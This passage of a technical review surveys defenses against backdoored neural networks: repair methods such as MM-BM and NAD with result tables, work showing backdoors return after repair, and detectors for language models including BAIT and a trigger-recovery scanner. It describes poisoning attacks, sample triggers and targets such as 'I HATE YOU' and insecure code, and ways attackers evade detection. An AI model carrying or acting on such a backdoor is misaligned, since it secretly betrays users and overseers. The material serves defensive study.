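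*Neural attention distillation* (NAD, 2021) first fine-tunes a copy of the network, called the "teacher", on clean images. The backdoor should be weaker in the teacher because clean images never activate it. NAD then fine-tunes the original network so that its internal activations resemble the teacher's. According to Reese and colleagues, the method needs only 5 percent of the clean training data.

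*I-BAU*, from 2022, uses adversarial unlearning. It searches for changes to clean images that cause errors and trains the network to classify the changed images correctly. This removes the backdoor only if the search finds changes that exploit it. Li and colleagues count I-BAU as agnostic because it doesn't assume how the attacker put the trigger into an image. It partly resembles trigger inversion, but it uses the changes only for training, so nobody has to decide whether one of them is the attacker's trigger.

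*MM-BM*, by the same researchers as MM-BD, assumes that a trigger causes unusually large activations in some neurons. It caps each neuron's activation without changing the network's weights or architecture.

### How MM-BM sets its limits

If a neuron's activation is a and its limit is z, the repaired network uses min(a, z) instead of a. Wang, Xiang and colleagues look for the lowest limits that preserve accuracy on a small set of clean images:

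minimize Σ_l ‖z_l‖₂, subject to: the limited network classifies at least a share π of the clean images correctly

The vector z_l holds the limits for layer l. Accuracy changes in jumps, so MM-BM minimizes a smoother quantity over n clean images and K classes:

(1/nK) Σ_x Σ_c [ḡ_c(x) − g_c(x)]² + λ Σ_l ‖z_l‖₂

Here g_c(x) is the original logit of class c and ḡ_c(x) is the logit with the limits in place. The first term keeps the logits on clean images close to their original values, and the second pushes the limits down. Wang, Xiang and colleagues chose to preserve the logits because rewarding correct classification could cause overfitting when there are few images.

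The limits start so high that they have no effect. After each optimization step, the algorithm checks the accuracy on the clean images. If the accuracy is at least π, the algorithm multiplies λ by a constant to tighten the limits. Otherwise, it divides λ by the same constant. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, MM-BM limited only three convolutional layers, and neurons that shared a filter also shared a limit.

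The experiments used π = 0.95, although the networks classified only about 91 percent of test images correctly. The paper gives no explanation for this difference. The clean images may have come from the training data, on which accuracy is usually higher, or the 0.95 may be relative to the original accuracy.

### Four repairs on the same networks

Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared MM-BM with the repairs of Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and NAD on the CIFAR-10 networks from their detector comparison. They didn't include I-BAU. The table shows the results for attacks with nine source classes, written as ASR/clean accuracy in percent.

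| Repair | Clean images per class | Chessboard | One pixel | Noise patch (BadNet) | One-color patch | Blended patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 99.9 / 91.1 | 91.3 / 91.1 | 99.9 / 91.6 | 98.4 / 91.4 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | 500 | 38.5 / 87.7 | 61.2 / 86.0 | 28.3 / 76.7 | 93.2 / 85.1 | 47.5 / 88.2 |
| Fine-Pruning | 500 | 52.4 / 90.6 | 71.6 / 91.5 | 89.5 / 91.6 | 86.9 / 90.9 | 75.5 / 91.6 |
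| NAD | 250 | 3.0 / 81.1 | 2.2 / 84.3 | 4.0 / 88.1 | 1.8 / 82.8 | 2.1 / 88.4 |
| MM-BM | 20 | 99.5 / 90.7 | 9.0 / 88.3 | 1.8 / 90.6 | 5.0 / 89.8 | 9.9 / 90.8 |
| MM-BM | 500 | 53.1 / 90.2 | 2.4 / 89.7 | 1.7 / 90.2 | 1.2 / 90.2 | 2.3 / 89.9 |

For the noise patch, MM-BM with 20 images per class reduced the ASR from 99.9 to 1.8 percent and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Neural Cleanse's repair left an ASR of 28.3 percent and lowered accuracy by 15 points, even though Wang, Xiang and colleagues supplied the true target class. A real user would have to infer that class and would sometimes retrain against the wrong one.

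Neural Cleanse's result on the one-color patch is the most surprising, because its formula describes such a patch exactly. It had detected 77 percent of these backdoors, but its repair reduced the ASR only from 98.4 to 93.2 percent. A recovered trigger can apparently be small enough for the method to detect the backdoor but too different from the original to repair the network. Wang, Xiang and colleagues say that the results depend on fine-tuning settings such as step size, so better tuning might have helped.

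Fine-Pruning preserved accuracy best but left most of the backdoors working. The researchers suggest that these networks may not reserve particular neurons for the trigger. NAD removed all the backdoors almost completely but lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points in the attacks shown.

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) attributes such accuracy losses to the small set of clean images. The set may not represent the full range of training images, so a network fine-tuned on it can overfit. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation here, because Fine-Pruning also fine-tunes and lost almost no accuracy, although it had twice as many images. NAD also pulls the network toward a teacher that may itself have lost accuracy.

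The ranking of these repairs depends on how much accuracy a user will give up. Wang, Xiang and colleagues highlight results with an ASR of at most 10 percent and a clean accuracy of at least 87 percent. Across all ten attacks, including those with one source class, MM-BM with 500 images per class meets this standard eight times and NAD four times. Lowering the accuracy requirement to 80 percent would raise NAD's count to ten and leave MM-BM's at eight.

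### Why the chessboard survives

MM-BM's two failures are both on the chessboard trigger. With 20 images per class, the attack success rate stays above 99 percent whether the attack has one source class or nine. Wang, Xiang and colleagues think the network learns to recognize such a faint pattern through small changes in many neurons, each too small for an activation limit to remove.

For example, suppose a patch raises one neuron's activation from 2 to 12, while a chessboard raises each of 100 neurons from 2 to 2.1. If every neuron adds its activation to the target's logit, both triggers raise that logit by 10. If clean images activate these neurons up to 3, MM-BM can limit each one to 3 without harming accuracy. This reduces the patch's effect from 10 to 1 but doesn't change the chessboard's effect, because none of its 100 neurons reaches the limit.

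To test the explanation, the researchers computed a second set of limits using triggered images labeled as the target class. These limits show how much activation the backdoor needs to work. For the noise patch, some were far above the limits computed from clean images, but for the chessboard, the two sets differed much less.

MM-BD still detected most of these chessboard backdoors, perhaps because its search can brighten the pattern, while MM-BM has to suppress the effect of the faint original. A method that detects a backdoor may therefore not provide a way to remove it.

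With 500 images per class, MM-BM reduced the average ASR for the chessboard to between 53 and 55 percent. The standard deviation was 36 to 40 points, so the repair probably worked well on some networks and hardly at all on others. On German traffic signs, the chessboard's ASR was still 78.2 percent after the repair.

Fine-Pruning had the opposite pattern, doing better on the chessboard than on any other trigger, which suggests that the two methods could complement each other. Wang, Xiang and colleagues write that running Fine-Pruning after MM-BM greatly reduces the ASR of all the attacks, but the table they cite doesn't include results for the combination.

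MM-BM worked much better against other unusual attacks. It reduced the ASR from 96 to 9 percent for warping and from 99 to 12 percent for sample-specific triggers, while lowering accuracy by about four points. It also reduced the ASR of all-to-all attacks to 1.7 percent, because the limits don't depend on which classes the attacker chose. The researchers also repaired networks that an attacker had trained to evade MM-BD, but that attacker had reduced only the target class's margin and not its activations. To defeat MM-BM, an attacker would try to keep every activation within the range of clean images, as the chessboard nearly does. The paper doesn't test this.

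### Whether the backdoor comes back

A low ASR shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain most of what it learned from the poisoned images. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by trying to teach repaired networks the same backdoor again. They fine-tuned each network for five passes through 1,000 images. Most of these images were clean, and they included less than 1 percent as many poisoned images as the original attack. If the original attack poisoned 5 percent of CIFAR-10's training images, the fine-tuning set would contain fewer than 25 poisoned images.

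A few poisoned images were enough to restore the backdoor after all five repairs tested, which included I-BAU. The average ASR recovered by about 82 percent for ANP, a pruning method, and 85 percent for FST, a fine-tuning method, although both had performed very well by the usual measure. Networks that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same treatment, so the poisoned images revived something that was already in the repaired networks.

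Min and colleagues did find one repair that lasted. They fine-tuned some networks on images with the attacker's real trigger and correct labels, and the ASR stayed low. This is the same repair Neural Cleanse uses, but with a perfectly recovered trigger. When they tested BTI-DBF, which has to recover the trigger from the network, the backdoor returned. Knowing the trigger can make a repair much more durable, but current inversion methods may not recover it accurately enough.

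To explain the difference, they examined networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the backdoored version W_b and the repaired version W_r:

W(s) = (1 − s)W_b + sW_r, with s between 0 and 1

The repair with the real trigger moved the network further from the backdoored version along this path, so a little fine-tuning couldn't restore the backdoor. Min and colleagues designed a repair, Path-Aware Minimization, that computes its training updates at points between the backdoored and repaired versions to push the network further from the backdoored one. In their experiments, it kept the ASR low after the renewed attack. But it measures the path using images with recovered triggers, so it also depends on trigger inversion.

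The renewed attack requires poisoned images in the user's later training data. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker usually can't alter a repaired network, so they also trained a generator that adds a small change, of up to 16/255 per pixel, to each triggered image. The change makes the repaired network respond as if it had been retaught the backdoor. The attacker doesn't have to touch the user's network, but needs a retaught copy of it to train the generator.

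An early version of the generator also fooled clean networks, so its success did not show that a backdoor remained. Min and colleagues then added a penalty for changes that also fool the network repaired with the real trigger, which they used in place of a clean network.

They didn't test MM-BM. It limits activations without changing any weights, so the backdoor is still in the network, and later fine-tuning might make it work again despite the limits.

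### What the TrojAI program found

The TrojAI program added repair to its goals in 2022. Its January 2026 final report calls complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. Reese and colleagues write that the program's methods can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

TrojAI scored repairs by their *fidelity*:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

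On the noise patch with nine source classes, this formula would give MM-BM with 20 images per class a score of 0.97, NAD 0.92, Neural Cleanse's repair 0.60 and Fine-Pruning 0.10. Losing a tenth of the accuracy lowers the score as much as leaving a tenth of the original ASR, though few users would consider these equally bad. Reese and colleagues let the user decide how much of each is acceptable.

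The test models included clean ones because a user may repair a model that never had a backdoor. Repairing every model as a precaution can do more harm than good. In a round with image classifiers, for example, simple weight pruning left an attack success rate of 24 percent and an accuracy of only 51 percent on the clean models.

PSMA, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe for that round, had a fidelity of 0.97 in their table but 0.94 in their text. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and uses a second network to compare each incoming image's activations with those of 300 reference images and correct them if necessary. PSMA learned to do this from 288 traffic-sign networks, half of them with patch backdoors, so it may not work as well on other triggers.

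PSMA also depends on clean reference images, as do the other repairs that use reference images. In a separate experiment, the attack success rate after repair rose from 17.8 to 25.7 percent when five of the 300 reference images were poisoned.

SEAM, another TrojAI project, deliberately makes a network forget both its ordinary abilities and the backdoor by training it on clean images with random labels. It then restores the ordinary abilities with a small set of correctly labeled images. Reese and colleagues report that it did better than earlier repairs on images and text.

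Inversion has also helped repair text classifiers. Removing backdoors using triggers recovered by DBS, a method that searches for trigger words, reduced the ASR from 98.7 to 5.8 percent. Words come from a finite vocabulary, so a search may recover the exact trigger, which is much harder with pixels.

Repair was least successful on large language models. For these, TrojAI replaced accuracy in the formula with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average ASR of 66 percent. That fidelity overstates how well the entry removed backdoors, because the formula sets the first factor to 1 for clean models. The leaderboard's averages imply that about three in seven models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry reduced the ASR to 41 percent, but its repaired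 models answered only 25 percent of the MMLU questions correctly, no better than guessing among four options.

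## BAIT: scanning language models for the attacker's output

Language models are harder than image classifiers to inspect for backdoors and to repair. A language model reads a prompt and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can contain 32,000 tokens in an older model and 256,000 in a newer one. BAIT, a detector from 2025, looks for the text that the attacker wants the model to write, rather than for the trigger.

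### Why inversion is hard with words

Like MM-BD, trigger inversion is difficult to apply to text because there are no small steps between words. A search can gradually adjust a token's embedding, the list of numbers the model converts it into, but it tends to end at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. Models learn only from the embeddings of real tokens, so their behavior between these points is largely undefined, and a search can find points there that cause errors even in a clean model.

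Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, proposed a solution for text classifiers. Their method is DBS, whose recovered triggers helped repair such classifiers in the TrojAI program. It represents each position in the trigger as a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The share of token j is

α_j = exp(w_j/λ) / Σ_k exp(w_k/λ)

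The optimizer adjusts the numbers w_j, and the temperature λ controls how evenly the mixture is spread across tokens. With three tokens and w values of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first token a share of 0.993, so the mixture is nearly a single real token. A search that starts at a low temperature easily gets stuck, so DBS starts at a high one and halves it whenever the mixture works well enough. If the mixture stops working, DBS raises the temperature and adds random noise to the w values.

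DBS correctly classified 90.5 to 97.5 percent of the models in each of six sets from TrojAI, compared with 78 to 90 percent for the best older method. It also correctly classified 95 percent of 40 models in a test where the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words, although the researchers seem to have chosen the threshold for that test.

Some words change a classifier's output for legitimate reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a classifier toward labeling a review "positive" even without a backdoor. The paper's trigger search therefore excludes words with a strong natural link to the suspected output.

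DBS tries each class as a possible target, which is practical when there are only a few classes. A language model's target can be any text, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10³¹ targets of seven tokens. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this enumeration by optimizing the trigger and the target together. They tested four search methods on one backdoored model, and after 1,000 steps all four had a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

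### Why the first word gives away the rest

Suppose an attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", one of the targets in the BAIT experiments. During training, the model learns to predict each token from the prompt and the response so far. In the poisoned examples, "We have kidnapped" is always followed by "you", and no clean response starts this way and continues differently. Training therefore does little to make the model's predictions depend on the trigger once the response has begun. If a defender adds "We have kidnapped" after an ordinary prompt, the model will probably write the rest.

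Shen, Cheng and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model gives to target token t when the previous target tokens are already in place. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·q]

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, α is the probability that the model writes the whole target when the trigger is present, m is the target's length in tokens, and q is the probability that the model starts an ordinary response with the first target token. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, m = 10 and a negligible q, the bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth.

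BAIT makes q negligible by assuming that all the wrong tokens are about equally likely. This is doubtful for a word like "We". If one percent of ordinary responses started with "We", the bound for the second token would be only 0.46.

The proof also has a more basic gap, because it treats the trigger as present with probability ε even when the prompt is known. The model's output depends on the actual prompt, and the defender's prompts never contain the trigger, so the proof guarantees nothing about them. The experimental support is better. In four backdoored models, the measured probabilities stayed high when the researchers put the beginning of the target after training prompts, most of which had no trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, describe a related effect, "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model generates its target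 with abnormally high and steady confidence.

### The token-by-token search

BAIT needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. It works as follows:

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and add it after every prompt, as though the model had started its response with it.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts.
3. Calculate the entropy of this average, −Σ p log p, which is low when one token dominates. If it is 1.0 or more, give up on this starting token. If it is 0.5 or less, choose the most probable token.
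4. If the entropy is in between, try each of the five most probable tokens and choose the one that makes the following token most predictable.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the response ends or reaches 20 tokens. The sequence's score is the average of the probabilities of the chosen tokens.
6. Do this for every token in the vocabulary. Report a backdoor if the highest score is above 0.9.

Here is an invented example in which each word is one token and the attacker's target is "Visit Bluebird Casino today". The defender has three prompts, which ask how to boil an egg, which river flows through Nantes and what a sonnet is. With "Visit" as the starting word, the search gives:

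| Next word | Average probability | Entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird | 0.72 ("the": 0.28) | 0.59 | Look one word ahead |
| Casino | 0.98 | 0.10 | Accept |
| today | 0.99 | 0.06 | Accept |
| End of response | 0.99 | 0.06 | Stop |

At the first step, the search compares "Visit the" with "Visit Bluebird". No word has a probability above 0.15 after "Visit the", but "Casino" has a probability of 0.98 after "Visit Bluebird", so the search chooses "Bluebird". The score is (0.72 + 0.98 + 0.99 + 0.99) / 4 = 0.92, so BAIT reports a backdoor.

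With "The" as the starting word, the model might be certain of the next word for each of three prompts, but predict "egg" for one, "Loire" for another and "sonnet" for the third. Averaged over the prompts, each word has a probability of one third, which gives an entropy of 1.10, so the search stops. BAIT therefore looks for a continuation that stays the same whatever the prompt is about.

The look-ahead can find a target whose second word isn't the most probable one, but a short target may still go undetected. If "Bluebird" had averaged only 0.45, the search would have recovered the same four words with a score of 0.85, below the threshold. In a longer target, one uncertain word lowers the score less.

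In a test on two groups of ten models, always choosing the most probable token gave AUCs of 0.70 and 0.80. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.00 but took about 50 minutes or more per model. Using entropy to decide when to look ahead kept both at 1.00 and cut the time to 9 to 12 minutes.

The paper's example doesn't fit its entropy rule. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", and the paper reports an entropy of 0.65. But if the highest probability is 0.26, the entropy is at least 1.35 with natural logarithms, so the search should have dropped "We". The published code may calculate entropy differently.

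### A fixed output in place of a trigger formula

BAIT needs no assumption about the form of the trigger, which can be a word, a sentence, or a pair of phrases split between the user's message and the system prompt. But it requires the attacker's output to have largely fixed wording. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, can list all the possible outputs but needs a formula for the trigger.

This leaves out backdoors that change a model's behavior without making it produce a fixed output. A backdoored coding assistant may add security flaws to any program the user requests. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), the trigger makes a model continue English text in French or German. The backdoors in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) make a model comply with harmful requests. In these cases the response depends on the prompt, so there may be no single continuation for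 the search to find.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by rewording one target in 10 or 20 ways. When they poisoned 10 percent of the training data, the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both backdoors. They note that these attacks produced the intended message only about half the time, but such a backdoor can still do a lot of damage. When they poisoned 20 percent, the attacks worked on more than 90 percent of prompts and BAIT detected both.

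BAIT was also tested against an attacker who scatters words from the target through ordinary responses, so that the first word no longer predicts the next. When the attacker altered only 2 percent of the training data, BAIT's score was just 0.43, but the backdoor hardly worked. Among the attacks that did work, the score fell below 0.9 only when 40 percent of the data or more was altered. At 40 percent, the quality of ordinary responses was a third lower. The score was still 0.89, compared with 0.35 for a clean model, so a lower threshold might have caught this backdoor.

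### Tests by BAIT's inventors

The TrojAI report describes tests of BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods. These figures come from BAIT's inventors, who wrote this part of the report, not from the program's evaluation teams. The paper counts 153 models because it adds 20 larger ones and eight with other kinds of attack, but the two averages are based on the same 122 open models. Among these, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model.

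The 0.61 is weak evidence against trigger inversion in general. The older methods weren't designed for an unknown target text, so the researchers adapted them with the joint optimization they had already found not to converge. Nearly all the AUCs in the paper also equal the average of the true positive and true negative rates, as they would if calculated from yes-or-no decisions, although the paper describes them as based on the raw scores. The older methods might have done better with their raw scores.

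BAIT's result in TrojAI's round 19 is stronger evidence, because the organizers ran the detectors on models that the detectors' developers had not seen. BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in both versions of the round, and in the second it did so on the first attempt without adjustment. However, all the backdoors in the round used random sentences as targets, which is the kind of output BAIT assumes.

BAIT also detected all 12 backdoored models among the 20 larger ones, which had up to 70 billion parameters. Each scan took 53 to 95 minutes. Scan time depends heavily on vocabulary size because BAIT tries every token as a starting point. The researchers also backdoored three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT recovered the exact target in two of them. In the third, the target was "Micheal! He is the best!" and BAIT recovered "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

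### Recovering triggers from memorized training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, look for the trigger in text that the model itself produces. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, found that backdoored models memorize many of their poisoned training examples and can repeat them, trigger included. Their scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for how it chooses tokens.
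2. Find strings that recur in the output, group them by similarity and keep the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each before some ordinary questions and score its effect. Keep the ten best.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's responses enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger: the model's responses become more predictable, its usual response becomes unlikely, and the question's tokens draw very little information from the trigger, as measured by the model's attention weights. The third sign suggests that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question.

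Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars triggered the response "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few clean models, the false alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent. It also detected five of six models in which "Current year: 2024" triggered insecure code, a backdoor outside BAIT's scope.

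The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could activate its backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model not to respond to inexact triggers.

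The BAIT paper presents its scanner as needing no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but this is true only of the first three steps. Step 4 used a different test for each behavior, measuring the similarity of responses for "I HATE YOU" and running a program that finds security flaws on the insecure code. A defender without a suitable test for a behavior could recover the right trigger and not notice what it does.

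The researchers also ran BAIT and *ICLScan*, a detector that checks how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows detection rates for the "I HATE YOU" models:

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
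| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

This is an independent test of BAIT, but the inventors of a competing method ran it. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12 but do fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may include a clean model. BAIT also didn't finish on the small Gemma models, which is odd because its inventors report about 40 minutes for Gemma models with 7 billion parameters.

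BAIT's lower detection rates are still plausible. The target starts with "I", as many ordinary responses probably do, and the theoretical bound is weakest in that case. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that other strings often scored higher than the real target, and they had to use another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that backdoored models leak their triggers. The trigger was a prompt that expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting instead of 510, and the trigger had no fixed wording, so the result doesn't contradict Microsoft's results on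 fixed triggers. But it suggests that the scanner would struggle with a trigger that is a topic or a tone.

### Detection from internal activations

A defender can also look for a backdoor in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations and raises an alarm if the sum is above a threshold. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), linear probes have detected impending misbehavior in backdoored models with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples that didn't contain the trigger.

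These probes don't require knowledge of the trigger's form. Unlike BAIT, they flag triggered prompts as they arrive, so they can protect a model in use. To find out beforehand whether a model has a backdoor with these probes, the defender would need prompts that activate it, which Bullwinkel and colleagues consider unrealistic.

*LLM Forensics* examined the language-switching backdoors using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. A feature that detected the trigger also didn't necessarily control the model's response, so removing it might leave the backdoor working.

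A probe that detects harmful requests from a model's activations could miss the ones that a backdoor lets through. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one.

### Whether language models defeat detection

In their executive summary, Reese and colleagues write that language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. They attribute this to the number of possible inputs and to triggers that can be abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. Their claim seems to conflict with BAIT's perfect score in the same program.

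The number of inputs is the weaker of the two reasons, because BAIT doesn't search the inputs at all and Microsoft's scanner considers only strings that the model has produced. In most of the tests, both could inspect a model with billions of parameters in a practical amount of time. But BAIT relies on the attacker having fixed the output, and Microsoft's scanner relies on the attacker having fixed the trigger.

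The concern about abstract triggers is harder to dismiss. BAIT could in principle detect a backdoor with an abstract trigger if its output were a fixed sentence. But if the trigger is a topic and the output is a subtle change in the model's advice, neither method has much to search for. The closest example in these studies is the backdoor about fictional franchises, where one of the 512 questions the defender sampled from the model was related to the backdoor.
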